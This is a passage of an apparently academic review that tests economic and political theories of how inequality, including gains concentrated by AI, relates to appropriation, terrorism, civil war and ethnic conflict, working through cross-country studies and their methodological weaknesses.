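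The model economy has two industries, one that relies mostly on capital and one mostly on labour. World markets set the prices of what they sell. Workers can take a job in either industry or turn to appropriation, which produces nothing and seizes part of what others earn. Appropriators may be car-stereo thieves or guerrillas who tax a territory. As their number, N, grows, their total share of output, S, also grows, but each additional appropriator adds less to it because they get in each other's way.

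Workers keep moving between jobs and appropriation until both pay the same. If w is the wage, r the return on a unit of capital, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers, this happens when:

S / N = w / (rK + wL)

The left side is the share of output that each appropriator gets. The right side is one worker's wage as a fraction of what the economy would earn if everyone had a job. When capital's return rises relative to wages, the right side shrinks, so appropriation pays better than work. More workers then turn to appropriation, until crowding makes the two sides equal again.

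Now suppose the capital-heavy industry becomes more productive. It expands and the labour-heavy industry contracts, releasing more workers per unit of capital than the growing industry would hire at current wages. Wages fall and the return on capital rises. Progress that favours neither capital nor labour within the industry has this effect too, so it doesn't require machines that replace people.

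In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's numerical examples, there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and N workers who turn to appropriation seize a share N / (150 + N) of output. If a unit of capital earns 60% as much as a worker, 10 workers turn to appropriation and take about 6% of output. If the capital-heavy industry then becomes 10% more productive, the return on capital rises about 21% and wages fall about 9%, so a unit of capital earns 80% as much as a worker. Thirty workers then turn to appropriation and take about 17% of output. In another of their examples, a 5% productivity gain makes the economy richer, but bigger gains lead to so much appropriation that total output falls. If the gains are big enough, even the owners of capital end up poorer.

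In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, appropriation can grow even when wages rise. In the short run, when capital cannot move between industries, a boom in the capital-heavy industry raises wages, but the income available to seize rises faster, provided that capital can replace labour about as easily in one industry as in the other. Dube and Vargas found support for the general idea in Colombia, where conflict increased when the price of coffee fell and when the price of oil rose. Equal cash grants do not reduce conflict in the model, because people receive them whether they work or steal, but a wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital draws people back to work.

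AI resembles the model's capital-heavy industry in that it needs expensive chips and buildings and has brought large profits to some owners. The rest of the comparison is weak in rich countries. An armed group can seize coffee, oil or diamonds, or tax the people who produce them. It can't do the same with AI wealth, which consists largely of share value, contracts and software, and burning down a data centre yields no loot. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about theft, fraud and extortion, much of which has no political aim, than about machine-breaking or terrorism.

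AI could also undermine one of the model's conditions, that appropriation must use more labour relative to capital than the economy as a whole. If software lets one fraudster do the work of fifty, stealing depends less on cheap labour. The model may fit best in poor countries that mine metals for chips and power lines, where armed groups can reach the mines and the state is weak. More extortion there during an AI boom would support the theory, while an attack on an AI laboratory would be almost no evidence for or against it.

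### Elites who give way and elites who fall out

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model how the rich respond to the threat of revolution. In a simple version of their model, a small elite receives a share θ of national income. A revolution would destroy a share μ of the economy and give everyone else what remained, so the poor gain from revolution if θ is larger than μ. If the elite has 40% and a revolution would destroy 30%, the poor would go from 60% of the original income to 70%. The elite can prevent a revolution by giving up some income, but the poor can threaten one only at the rare moments when they are organised, and they know the elite may take the money back afterwards. Extending the vote makes a promise of continued redistribution believable because it gives the poor the power to tax.

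Acemoglu and Robinson argue that inequality raises the threat of violence, but that the threat often produces reform. In their account, violence follows when elites cannot make a believable promise of reform, or when they find repression easier than concessions. AI could raise the threat by increasing owners' share of income. It could also make repression easier, as Clarke and Whittlestone fear. Owners who need fewer workers also have less to fear from a strike. In a democracy, a dissatisfied majority can already vote to tax AI profits. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, mass violence over AI should be more likely where votes do not lead to redistribution.

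Critics doubt that history has followed this model closely. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in only slightly more than half. Acemoglu and Robinson also largely assume that the poor can act together in a crisis, which Olson and Tullock dispute.

Building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, Peter Turchin argues that states become unstable when ordinary people's living standards stagnate, the government runs short of money, and more people aspire to elite positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this surplus of aspirants "elite overproduction" and expects some of them to organise popular anger. His index multiplies measures of the three pressures together, so it stays low if any one of them is close to zero. AI could enlarge the surplus quickly by removing junior posts in law, finance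 and software while universities keep producing graduates. Heath's warning of an American civil war depends on much the same mechanism. The surplus is hard to see in the data so far, since young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI but graduate unemployment has not jumped.

In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States, peaking around 2020. Admirers cite the riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 as evidence that he was right. Sceptics reply that a pandemic and a police killing help explain what happened, that Turchin already knew the history when he chose his indicators, and that "elite" is vague enough to include almost any educated rebel. A fair test for AI would require naming the occupations and the years in advance.

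### Theories about technology and AI

Anti-technology extremists believe that people must use violence or sabotage to stop technology as a system. Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* sorts their grievances into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost jobs, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern the loss of meaning, identity and control over one's life. Existential grievances concern a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation. Sharing AI gains would address only the material grievances. Someone who believes AI will kill everyone has the same reason to attack an AI company however its profits are shared.

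Lubrano associates this extremism with insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances over AI to spread well beyond these groups, including to people who belong to no movement. One reason is the accountability gap, in which an AI system harms someone and no person is clearly answerable. For example, a benefits office may refuse a claim because of an algorithm designed months earlier by people who had never heard of the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people who cannot find anyone responsible may attack visible targets, such as executives, local officials and data centres, and that attackers may move to easier targets as others gain protection.

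It is uncertain whether people who can't identify a culprit will turn on a substitute target, as Veilleux-Lepage suggests. Veilleux-Lepage accepts that people mobilise more readily when they have someone to blame, so the lack of a culprit could just as easily leave them resigned. The difficulty of finding someone to blame is not new. In *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer facing eviction asks whom to shoot, and the man on the tractor cannot tell him. Researchers could test the claim by comparing layoffs that workers can blame on a particular manager with similar layoffs that they can't. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, the layoffs without a culprit should lead to more hostility towards symbols of AI.

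Veilleux-Lepage's other mechanism, the tempo problem, is that AI changes work, government and private life faster than courts, legislatures, training schemes and welfare systems can adapt, so people with a complaint conclude that they have no legal remedy. If this is right, violence should be most likely where firms and governments adopt AI quickly and institutions respond slowly. Opponents of data centres still have a legal remedy, at least for now, because they have stopped projects through local politics, but workers have no comparable veto over the software their employer buys.

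Veilleux-Lepage makes modest claims for these ideas. The article tests no hypothesis against representative data, does not predict how much violence will occur or when, and relies mainly on cases from North America, Britain and Western Europe. It treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for this violence. Grievance is also little help to a police force or city council trying to identify who might become violent, because complaints about AI are very common and violence is rare.

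### Predictions compared

| Theory | Who should act | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative deprivation (Gurr) | People who get less than they think they deserve, including some who are well off | When action seems justified and likely to work | The government, or whoever they blame |
| J-curve (Davies) | Workers who were prospering until recently | Soon after a sharp reversal | The government |
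| Group deprivation (Runciman) | Occupations or regions that AI harms as a whole | When members compare their group with one that is gaining | The group that is gaining |
| Tunnel effect (Hirschman and Rothschild) | People still waiting for their share | Years into a boom, or early on if the winners seem to be outsiders | The established order |
| Free-rider problem (Olson, Tullock) | Small groups, and people with private rewards | When one person's part makes a difference | Local projects, or property worth looting |
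| Organisation and resources (Tilly, McCarthy and Zald) | Members of existing networks | When money, allies and opportunities appear | Whatever the organisers choose |
| Opportunity cost | Unemployed and low-paid people | When wages fall | Whatever offers a return |
| Prize and wages (Dal Bó and Dal Bó) | Workers whose pay lags behind the return on capital | During a boom in a capital-heavy industry | Wealth they can seize |
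| Concessions under threat (Acemoglu and Robinson) | The poorer majority | When they can organise and elites offer no believable reform | The state and the rich |
| Elite overproduction (Turchin) | Graduates shut out of elite jobs, with popular support | When living standards stagnate and the state is short of money | The state and established elites |
| Anti-technology grievances (Lubrano) | People who reject technology as a system | When they see a threat to livelihoods, meaning or survival | Machines, researchers and companies |
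| Accountability gap and tempo problem (Veilleux-Lepage) | People whom AI harms and who find no one answerable | When change outruns legal remedies | Visible stand-ins, such as executives, officials and data centres |

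## Comparing countries: income inequality and terrorism

Most tests of whether inequality leads to terrorism compare countries, checking whether those with wide income gaps suffer more attacks than otherwise similar countries with narrow ones. Krieger and Meierrieks (2019) point out in *Income inequality, redistribution and domestic terrorism* that only eight of the 43 statistical studies of terrorism's causes that Gassebner and Luechinger reviewed in 2011 considered income inequality. Their own study is the most detailed test so far, and it found more terrorism in more unequal countries. Other studies found a weak link or none, and terrorism itself seems to make countries more unequal.

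### From attack counts to an effect size

Krieger and Meierrieks studied 113 countries from 1984 to 2012. Their main analysis has 2,317 observations, each covering one country in one year. The outcome is the number of domestic terrorist attacks, in which the attackers, the victims and the place all belong to one country. The counts come from the Global Terrorism Database, which other researchers had already sorted into domestic and transnational attacks. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100, because that is the inequality people live with. The Gini figures come from the Standardized World Income Inequality Database, which adjusts national data to make them comparable.

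Attack counts are very lopsided. The average was about 13 a year, but one country had 1,252 in a single year. An ordinary regression, which fits a straight line, would bend towards a few extreme cases and could predict a negative number of attacks. Krieger and Meierrieks therefore used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary far more than chance alone would produce. In this model the causes multiply:

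expected attacks = e^(0.071 × Gini + the effects of other factors)

One extra Gini point raises the expected number of attacks in the following year by 7.4% (e^0.071 ≈ 1.074), regardless of how many attacks the country started with.

Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many ways that could affect terrorism, so the analysis controlled for democracy, civil war, population, income per person, government spending and the share of people in ethnic groups shut out of power. It also adjusted for each year and each region of the world. A country had over four times as many attacks in a year of civil war. Doubling the share of people in excluded groups went with roughly a third more attacks. Income per person made no clear difference in these data, although unequal countries had more terrorism.

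The link between inequality and terrorism held when Krieger and Meierrieks counted victims instead of attacks, and when they replaced the Gini with a measure of pay gaps between industries. It shrank to about 5% per point when they left out both Western Europe, where governments redistribute most, and South America, where inequality is highest.

The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. Krieger and Meierrieks illustrate it with predictions of 4.1 attacks a year for a country with a Gini of 30, 5.8 at the average of 38, and 9.5 at 50. These predictions rise by only about 4% per Gini point, not 7.4%. They are consistent with a version of the model that doesn't adjust for region and year, in which the effect is 4.3%.

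### Which causes which

Inequality could cause terrorism, but terrorism could also cause inequality, which researchers call reverse causation. A government under attack may take money from welfare to pay for police and soldiers. Attacks can also cut wages in tourism while raising them in the defence industry.

Economists try to separate the two directions of causation with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Krieger and Meierrieks used three, including the share of working-age people who are between 40 and 59. People usually earn most at that age, so when an unusually large generation reaches it, competition for well-paid jobs holds down their pay and narrows the income gap. Terrorism this year cannot change how many people were born fifty years ago. If countries with large middle-aged generations have less inequality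 and fewer attacks, and the size of those generations has no other effect on attacks, inequality must be causing some of the terrorism.

The researchers first predict each country's Gini from the instrument and the controls. They then add the prediction error to the model of attacks as an extra control, so that the estimated effect of inequality comes from the part of the Gini that the instrument explains. The table compares the results with estimates from the same observations without an instrument.

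| Instrument | Why it should shift inequality | Extra attacks per Gini point, with instrument | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's Gini ten years earlier | Inequality persists | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Share of working-age people aged 40–59 | A crowded generation earns less at its peak | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Farming's share of the economy | Early industry enriches a few people | 7.1% | 7.5% |

All three results depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. A country's Gini changes little in ten years, and whatever made the country both unequal and violent a decade ago is probably still there. Countries with few middle-aged people tend to have many young ones, and Henrik Urdal found more terrorism in young countries, although Gassebner and Luechinger did not. The age instrument also became too weak to use once Krieger and Meierrieks adjusted for region and year, so the largest figure in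 the table comes from the model with the fewest controls.

Farming's share of the economy is a doubtful instrument for inequality because rural life may itself reduce terrorism. Attackers who want attention have more targets and more reporters in cities. *Is there a relationship between inequality and terrorism?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ijaz, 2021) found fewer attacks where more people lived in the countryside. Krieger and Meierrieks are reassured by the near-zero correlation between farming's share of the economy and the number of attacks. But if farming lowers inequality and inequality causes attacks, farming countries should have fewer attacks, unless something else about those countries hides the difference.

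Later research found evidence of reverse causation, with terrorism raising inequality. Meierrieks (2025), in *The effect of terrorism on economic inequality in democracies and non-democracies*, examined 163 countries from 1980 to 2018 and found that more terrorism led to higher inequality of both income and wealth. This happened in democracies, where governments redistributed less through taxes and benefits as attacks increased, but not in non-democracies. Meierrieks found no sign that economic damage explained the effect. *The Effect of Terrorism on Income Inequality* (2024), which covers 139 countries from 1994 to 2018, also found that terrorism increased inequality, even before taxes and benefits, partly because attacks weakened institutions, raised military spending and deterred foreign investors.

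Inequality could lead to attacks, and attacks could make governments less generous, which would increase inequality further. But if terrorism's effect on inequality explained most of the original link, the link should have shrunk when the instruments were used. Instead, it stayed about the same or grew. This is some evidence that inequality does raise terrorism, but it depends on the instruments, and all three have obvious flaws. The correlation is much more certain than how much of it comes from inequality causing terrorism.

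### Corrupt courts or angry citizens

According to relative deprivation theory, people turn to terrorism because the income gap itself angers them. Krieger and Meierrieks found more support for an indirect explanation. Rich people in very unequal countries can buy favourable laws and court decisions, and citizens who cannot get justice from the state have more reason to fight it. A weak legal system is also worse at catching terrorists.

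Krieger and Meierrieks tested this and found that inequality predicted worse institutions, which in turn predicted attacks. More unequal countries had more corruption, a weaker rule of law and less protection from abuses such as torture and political killing. Holding the rule of law constant reduced the effect of a Gini point from 7.4% to 5.8%, and holding human rights constant reduced it to 3.1%. They found no comparable evidence that inequality affected terrorism through education or investment.

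This method cannot establish the order of events. Governments often respond to terrorism with torture and arbitrary arrest, so human-rights abuse may be a result of attacks as well as a cause. Krieger and Meierrieks call their estimates of the indirect routes only suggestive. The part of the link between inequality and terrorism that institutions do not explain could reflect anger or something else nobody measured. Their earlier working paper, *Does Income Inequality Lead to Terrorism?* (2016), put more weight on frustration, but neither version includes a measure of it. Surveys, such as those reviewed by Franc and Pavlović, are better suited to measuring frustration.

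If inequality increases terrorism mainly by corrupting institutions, the danger from AI gains depends heavily on whether the people who receive them can buy judges, regulators and legislators. A country could then have very rich AI companies and little extra terrorism as long as its courts stayed honest.

Krieger and Meierrieks also measured redistribution by dividing the Gini before taxes and benefits by the Gini after them. A country whose taxes and benefits leave its Gini unchanged scores 1, and one that cuts its Gini by a third scores 1.5. For an otherwise average country, the model predicts 9.1 attacks a year at a score of 1 and 3.7 at a score of 1.5. But countries that redistributed more did not have clearly fewer victims. They also had somewhat less investment, and lower investment went with more terrorism in these data, which offset part of the benefit of redistribution.

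The paper uses Canada and Argentina as an example. Both had a Gini of about 45 before taxes and benefits, which lowered it to 30 in Canada but only to 42.5 in Argentina. Over the whole period, Canada had 24 terrorist attacks and Argentina had almost 300, about twelve times as many. But the model's coefficient implies that this difference in redistribution would give Argentina only about 2.4 times as many attacks as Canada, so most of the contrast must have other causes.

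Reverse causation is a greater concern for the redistribution result than for the inequality result, because Krieger and Meierrieks did not use an instrumental variable for redistribution. Meierrieks later found that terrorism leads democracies to redistribute less, so in some countries with little redistribution and many attacks, the attacks may have come first.

### Studies that found little or nothing

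Abadie (2004), in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism*, used a commercial risk agency's ratings of 186 countries for 2003–04 rather than attack counts. The ratings covered both domestic and foreign terrorism. Poorer countries at first appeared riskier, with 1% higher income per person associated with 0.17% lower risk. This link faded once he accounted for political rights, the number of languages spoken and geography, and it did not return when he used distance from the sea as an instrument for national income. The Gini coefficient also had no significant link with risk, but he tested it in only one version of the model and could not find an instrument that worked for it.

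Political freedom mattered more. Risk was highest in countries with intermediate political rights, lower in the most repressive states and lowest in free ones. Abadie suggests that governments in transition are often weak, as in Spain, where deaths from terrorism rose sharply when democracy began to replace dictatorship in the late 1970s. However, his ratings record what analysts expected to happen, so an agency that believed unstable half-democracies cause terrorism would have rated them as risky whether or not they had many attacks.

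Piazza (2006), in *Rooted in Poverty?*, tested six economic measures against recorded attacks in 96 countries from 1986 to 2002: income inequality (the Gini index), unemployment, inflation, growth, food supply and a general index of development. None predicted attacks or casualties. Attacks were more common in countries with large populations, many parties in parliament and worsening repression. The ten countries with the most attacks included Greece and France, along with India, Colombia and Yemen.

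Piazza's result is too imprecise to show that inequality does not matter, though it is often read that way. He averaged each country's record into a single observation, so the analysis had 95 observations. The estimate for the Gini was positive, but within its margin of error, a country with a Gini ten points higher could have had anywhere from one fewer attack to eight more over the seventeen years. His source, the US State Department, also recorded international incidents, which have less to do with local income gaps. In 2011, Piazza used data on domestic terrorism and found more of it in more unequal countries.

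That later study, *Poverty, Minority Economic Discrimination, and Domestic Terrorism*, found that countries where minorities faced economic discrimination had more domestic attacks, and that a country's overall wealth mattered less. *Ethnic Economic Inequality and Fatalities from Terrorism* supports this with data on 130 countries from 2001 to 2018, in which wider income gaps between ethnic groups went with more attacks and more people killed or injured. Together with Krieger and Meierrieks' finding on excluded groups, these results make the evidence linking terrorism to horizontal inequality, meaning inequality between groups, at least as strong as the evidence linking it to the Gini. AI gains that bypass one region or ethnic group would then be more dangerous than equally large gains that bypass scattered individuals.

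The effect of inequality may also depend on the kind of terrorism. *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (Enders, Hoover and Sandler, 2014) found that inequality raised terrorism before 1993, when left-wing groups were prominent, but not afterwards, when religious groups were. This makes sense if inequality feeds movements that are about inequality. Krieger and Meierrieks found a link in both periods, but it weakened from about 11% more terrorism per Gini point up to 1992 to about 6% later. A violent movement against AI companies might resemble the older left-wing groups more than the religious ones, unless its members mainly feared human extinction.

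Bandyopadhyay and Ijaz came closest to testing the kind of change that people fear from AI. They measured inequality by the share of income going to the top 1% or top 10%, which captures extreme concentration better than the Gini does. They also gave each country its own baseline and compared it with itself over time, so permanent features such as terrain or colonial history could not create a false link between inequality and terrorism. Krieger and Meierrieks adjusted only for world regions, so such features could still affect their results.

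Using data from 139 countries between 2001 and 2018, Bandyopadhyay and Ijaz found at most a weak positive relationship between income inequality and terrorism, slightly stronger in poorer countries. The relationship was also nonlinear, so a given increase in inequality did not have the same effect everywhere. This design would be expected to produce a weak result even if inequality mattered, because inequality changes little within a country over eighteen years. Still, the study provides little evidence that terrorism rises when the incomes of the top 1% pull ahead of everyone else's.

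Research on income, rather than inequality, has improved by comparing regions within countries. Enders and colleagues had found that attacks were concentrated in middle-income countries. Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann's *Income and Terrorism* (2024) followed 1,527 regions in 75 countries from 1970 to 2014, again giving each region its own baseline. Terrorism rose as poor regions became richer, peaked at an income of about $12,800 per person in 2005 prices, and then fell. The pattern was the same for every ideology examined, but left-wing and right-wing terrorism peaked at higher incomes than religious terrorism, according to the University of Bayreuth (2023).

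This curve could explain why straight-line tests find no link between poverty and terrorism, since the rise and the fall cancel out. It also means AI could make a poor region more violent by enriching it. A rich region that lost income to AI would move back towards the peak, but an average American region would have to lose more than two-thirds of its income to reach it.

Gassebner and Luechinger's *Lock, stock, and barrel* (2011) is the broadest test of economic explanations for terrorism. They tested 65 proposed causes in about 13 million regressions, varying which of the other causes they controlled for, to see which correlations held. This guards against researchers reporting, knowingly or not, only the combination of controls that produces a result. They concluded that "the level of economic development is of minor importance" at best. This conclusion is about poverty, which most of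 the studies they reviewed had examined. Few had examined inequality, so the conclusion should not be extended to it.

Østby and Arellano (2024), in *Fifty Shades of Deprivation*, blame the contradictions in this field on inconsistent definitions of deprivation. The studies in this section fit that explanation, since those of poverty or international attacks mostly found no link, while those of domestic attacks and gaps between people or groups more often found one. Krieger and Meierrieks add that their result holds even though many terrorists are relatively wealthy, because groups may prefer educated recruits and some well-off people fight because others are poor.

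### Three more Gini points in Canada

Even if each extra Gini point causes exactly 7.4% more attacks, that means few extra attacks in a country with little terrorism. For AI gains to raise Canada's Gini from 30 to 33 while nobody else gained or lost, a tiny group of owners would need new income equal to about 4.5% of the country's existing total income, which is a large gain for so few people.

Canada's 24 attacks in 29 years come to 0.83 a year. Three Gini points multiply that by e^(3 × 0.071), which is 1.24, and bring it to 1.02. The country would have one extra attack about every five years. Other values for the coefficient give somewhat different answers:

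| Effect of one Gini point | Rise from three points | Extra attacks in Canada | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (low end of the margin of error) | 13% | 0.11 a year | 9 years |
| 7.4% (main estimate) | 24% | 0.20 a year | 5 years |
| 10.6% (high end) | 35% | 0.29 a year | 3½ years |
| 12.7% (with the age instrument) | 43% | 0.36 a year | 3 years |

The expected number of attacks in Canada over a decade would be about ten instead of eight, too small a difference to tell from chance. The extra attacks would come from every kind of grievance that inequality might make worse, so only a fraction of them would be on AI companies.

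The same percentage increase means many more additional attacks in a country that already has a lot of terrorism. In a country with 50 attacks a year, a rise of three Gini points would add about twelve. So if AI raises inequality everywhere, most of the additional attacks should happen in countries that are already violent, many of which have no AI industry to attack. One very destructive attack could do more harm than all of these additional attacks combined, but the model predicts only the number of attacks, not how destructive the worst one will be.

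### Rich and poor countries

Some writers fear that the gap between countries that own AI and countries that do not will provoke cross-border attacks. Politicians made a similar argument about global wealth after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bill Clinton, for example, called terrorism the "dark side of globalization" and urged Americans to reduce disparities in wealth between countries, as Piazza recounts.

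The evidence that income gaps between countries cause terrorism is weak. Alan Krueger and David Laitin, whose work Abadie summarises, compared countries with similar civil liberties and found that poor countries did not produce more transnational terrorism than rich ones. Richer countries were more often the targets. Attackers may resent their wealth, but they could also want publicity, since attacks on Americans or Europeans get international coverage. Rich countries also send more soldiers, diplomats and tourists abroad, where attackers can reach them.

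None of this tests the effect of the income gap between countries itself. A proper test would compare pairs of countries to see whether people from one attack the other more often as the income gap between them grows, after accounting for wars, occupations and alliances. Worldwide trends are weak evidence because they provide only one case. In that one case, average incomes in different countries moved closer together after the 1990s, mainly because China and India grew, yet terrorism increased until 2014.

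Transnational terrorism is also a small part of the total. One database that Abadie cites recorded 240 international attacks in 2003 and 1,536 domestic ones. Here, too, terrorism may cause some of the inequality. *The Effect of Terrorism on Income Inequality* links attacks to a loss of foreign investment, especially in new factories and offices, and that loss would leave a poor country further behind.

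### Missing data and slow change

Inequality data are least reliable where terrorism is often worst. Many poor and war-torn countries rarely survey household incomes, so the database that Krieger and Meierrieks used fills the gaps with statistical estimates. Their alternative measure, based on industrial pay, avoids such estimates but leaves out farmers, informal workers and income from capital. The two measures are only moderately correlated (0.61). Random errors in the Gini coefficient would make a real effect of inequality on terrorism look smaller than it is. If the errors are systematically larger in violent countries, they could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

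Records of attacks have gaps too. The Global Terrorism Database relies mainly on press reports, and a bomb in a country with a free press is more likely to be reported than one in a dictatorship or a remote province. Free countries may therefore look more violent than they are, and some repressive ones more peaceful. Official lists are not necessarily better. Krueger and Laitin criticised the State Department's data, which Piazza used, and Secretary of State Colin Powell then admitted that the data contained errors and omissions.

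A country's Gini usually changes little from year to year, so twenty-nine years of records from one country are closer to a single observation than to twenty-nine. Better data would not solve this problem. Much of what Krieger and Meierrieks measured is therefore the difference between countries such as Brazil and Uruguay, whose levels of inequality have differed for generations. The fear about AI is that inequality will jump within a few years. People who have grown up with a wide gap may tolerate it more readily than people who see one develop, in which case 7.4% is too low. Alternatively, inequality may lead to terrorism through decades of corruption, in which case a sudden jump would have very little effect at first.

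## Comparing countries: inequality, civil war and riots

A terrorist attack needs only a few people, so a grievance that millions share may do little to explain it. Civil wars and riots need far more participants, so if inequality makes people violent, its effect should be easier to find in them. Political scientists have been looking for that effect since the 1960s.

### Contradictory results

*Inequality and Insurgency* (Muller and Seligson, 1987) compared countries' deaths from political violence. It found that income inequality, measured as the share of income going to the richest fifth of households, mattered more than unequal landholding, which many researchers then believed drove peasants to revolt. Income inequality still predicted deaths after Muller and Seligson allowed for repression, separatism and economic development.

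*Dependency and Political Instability in Third World Countries* (Wang, 1993) reanalysed the same data, and the effect of inequality disappeared. Muller and Seligson had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each country's death toll. The logarithm of 10,000 is only twice that of 100, so the bloodiest countries had less weight than in Wang's model, which was designed for counts. Wang found that partly repressive governments and separatist movements explained the deaths instead. Muller, Seligson and William Dixon replied in *Inequality and Political Violence Revisited* (Wang, Dixon and colleagues, 1993) that both methods mostly supported an effect of inequality if they used the same control variables.

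Lichbach (1989), in *An Evaluation of "Does Economic Inequality Breed Political Conflict?" Studies*, found the wider field just as divided, with studies in which inequality increased conflict, reduced it or made no difference. The results differed partly because researchers measured inequality in land or income, and conflict in deaths, riots or revolutions, in places as different as South Vietnamese provinces and American cities. Lichbach also noted that only one of these studies had predicted how large the effect should be, so a positive result of almost any size could pass as support.

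Inequality may also have opposing effects, since it gives the poor a reason to rebel and the rich the means to stop them. Jack Nagel suggested in 1974 that people resent a wide gap more than a narrow one, but seldom compare themselves with people whose lives are very different from theirs. Discontent would then peak at moderate inequality, and a straight line fitted to the data could slope up or down depending on which countries a researcher included. Christopher Cramer argues that very unequal societies do not usually rebel. People may accept the inequality, fear the state or be unable to organise.

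### Grievance or opportunity

In the early 2000s, two large studies of civil war persuaded many researchers that grievances explain very little about why these wars happen. Nearly every society has aggrieved people, the argument went, so the countries that have civil wars must be the ones where people have more opportunity to fight.

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, examined 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, a period with 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. Income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, did not come close to predicting where wars began. Nor did ethnic diversity or discrimination against minority languages and religions, and democracies were no safer than dictatorships with similar incomes. Wars were more common in poor countries, new states, mountainous terrain and oil exporters. Fearon and Laitin took these conditions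 as signs that a small guerrilla force could survive against a weak government. Because they had Gini figures for only 108 countries, and many of those figures were of poor quality, they concluded only that inequality had no powerful relationship with civil war.

In *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), Collier and Hoeffler studied 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. They compared five-year spells in which a war broke out with spells that stayed peaceful. The average Gini was 0.410 before wars and 0.406 in peaceful spells, and landholding was slightly more equal before wars. Neither measure was significant once they added controls. Wars were more likely where few young men were in secondary school, where the economy had been growing slowly, and where exports of raw materials, which rebels can loot or tax, made up about a third of national income.

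Collier and Hoeffler's test could easily have missed a moderate effect of inequality, because missing data left only 41 wars in the income-inequality analysis. If that analysis measures the Gini coefficient from 0 to 100, as the size of the estimate implies, a country ten points more unequal could have had anywhere from 18% lower to 65% higher odds of war. (For rare events such as civil war, odds are nearly the same as probability.) Collier, Hoeffler and Dominic Rohner (2009) overturned some of Collier and Hoeffler's earlier results, but still held that wars happen where they are feasible and that motives matter little.

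Both studies found that poor countries have more civil wars, but they explained it differently. Fearon and Laitin think low income matters because poor states have weak armies, police and administration. Collier and Hoeffler think it matters mainly because recruits give up little by joining a rebellion. They cite the Russian civil war, in which soldiers, mostly peasants, deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they were needed for the harvest. They also admit that low income could itself be a grievance, and that they cannot determine anyone's motives from their data.

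The disagreement matters for AI because AI could raise national income while lowering many people's wages. If poor countries have more wars because their states are weak, AI-driven growth should make war less likely even where workers gain nothing, as long as the government can tax the new income. If they have more wars because recruits have little to lose, a higher average income will not make people whose pay has fallen less likely to fight. Average income and ordinary wages probably rose together in most of the countries and years these studies cover, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

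On either explanation, Heath's civil war in America looks very unlikely. In Fearon and Laitin's model, an otherwise typical country had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within a decade if it was among the poorest tenth, but only a 1% chance if it was among the richest. Of the 114 wars they counted outside the colonial empires, two took place in the West. Rural guerrillas also fought most of these wars, and laid-off lawyers and programmers would have no obvious advantage in that kind of fighting. No country in the data had suddenly lost professional jobs to software, so the model can't rule out a war with that cause, but anyone predicting one needs other evidence.

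### Gaps between ethnic groups

Critics replied that Fearon, Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler had tested the wrong kind of inequality. Rebels usually fight on behalf of a group, and the Gini coefficient does not measure the gaps between groups, known as horizontal inequality.

Measuring the income of ethnic groups is hard, because few countries survey it and most of those are developing ones. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, estimated it from maps. They started with estimates of economic output in 1990 for each cell of a world grid, with cells one degree wide (roughly 110 kilometres at the equator). They laid maps of where ethnic groups live over this grid, added up the output within each group's territory and divided it by the group's population. They then compared the result with the country's average. In Yugoslavia, for example,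 Slovenes and Croats came out well above the average and the Albanians of Kosovo far below it.

They then checked which groups had links to a rebel organisation that began fighting between 1991 and 2005. To count, the organisation had to claim to fight for the group and recruit many of its members. Their inequality measure is the square of a logarithm:

inequality = [ln(group's income per person / country's average)]²

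The measure is zero for a group with the national average income, and it is the same for a group with half the average as for one with double. In their preferred model, the odds that a group would start a war were 2.3 times as high at half or double the average as at the average. At a third or triple, they were about eight times as high. Groups shut out of national government had 3.2 times the odds of those that shared power, whatever their wealth.

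Both rich and poor groups were more likely to fight. A poor group may think the state neglects it, while a rich one may think it is subsidising everyone else, as many people in Slovenia and Croatia did before they broke away. Wealth could also make a war easier to pay for. But oil doesn't explain the pattern, because the link between wealth and war became stronger when Cederman and colleagues left out oil income.

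The effect is much smaller in other versions of the analysis:

| Groups and years | Odds of war at half or double average income | At a third or triple |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of at least 500,000 people, 1991–2005 | 2.3 times | 8.1 times |
| All groups, 1991–2005 (without the control for political exclusion) | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Groups of at least 500,000 people, 1946–2005 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |

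Cederman and colleagues prefer the first row because their maps are too coarse to measure small groups well, and because incomes in 1990 are a poor guide to incomes in 1950. Their preference is reasonable, since such errors would normally make a real effect look smaller. But the preferred model rests on only 42 outbreaks of war, so the size of the effect is less certain than the eightfold figure alone suggests. Poor data can also hide inequality. In Myanmar, the grid shows almost no difference between the centre and the much poorer borderlands. *Triangulating Horizontal Inequality* (Cederman et al., 2015) acknowledges that some of these income estimates are of low quality.

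Because war can itself impoverish a group, Cederman and colleagues repeated the analysis without groups that were already fighting in 1990. The result barely changed. But when they separated wars over territory from wars over control of the national government, wealth gaps predicted only the wars over territory. This may be because a method based on maps can't detect the grievances of groups that live side by side, but the analysis still provides no evidence that wealth gaps lead to revolution.

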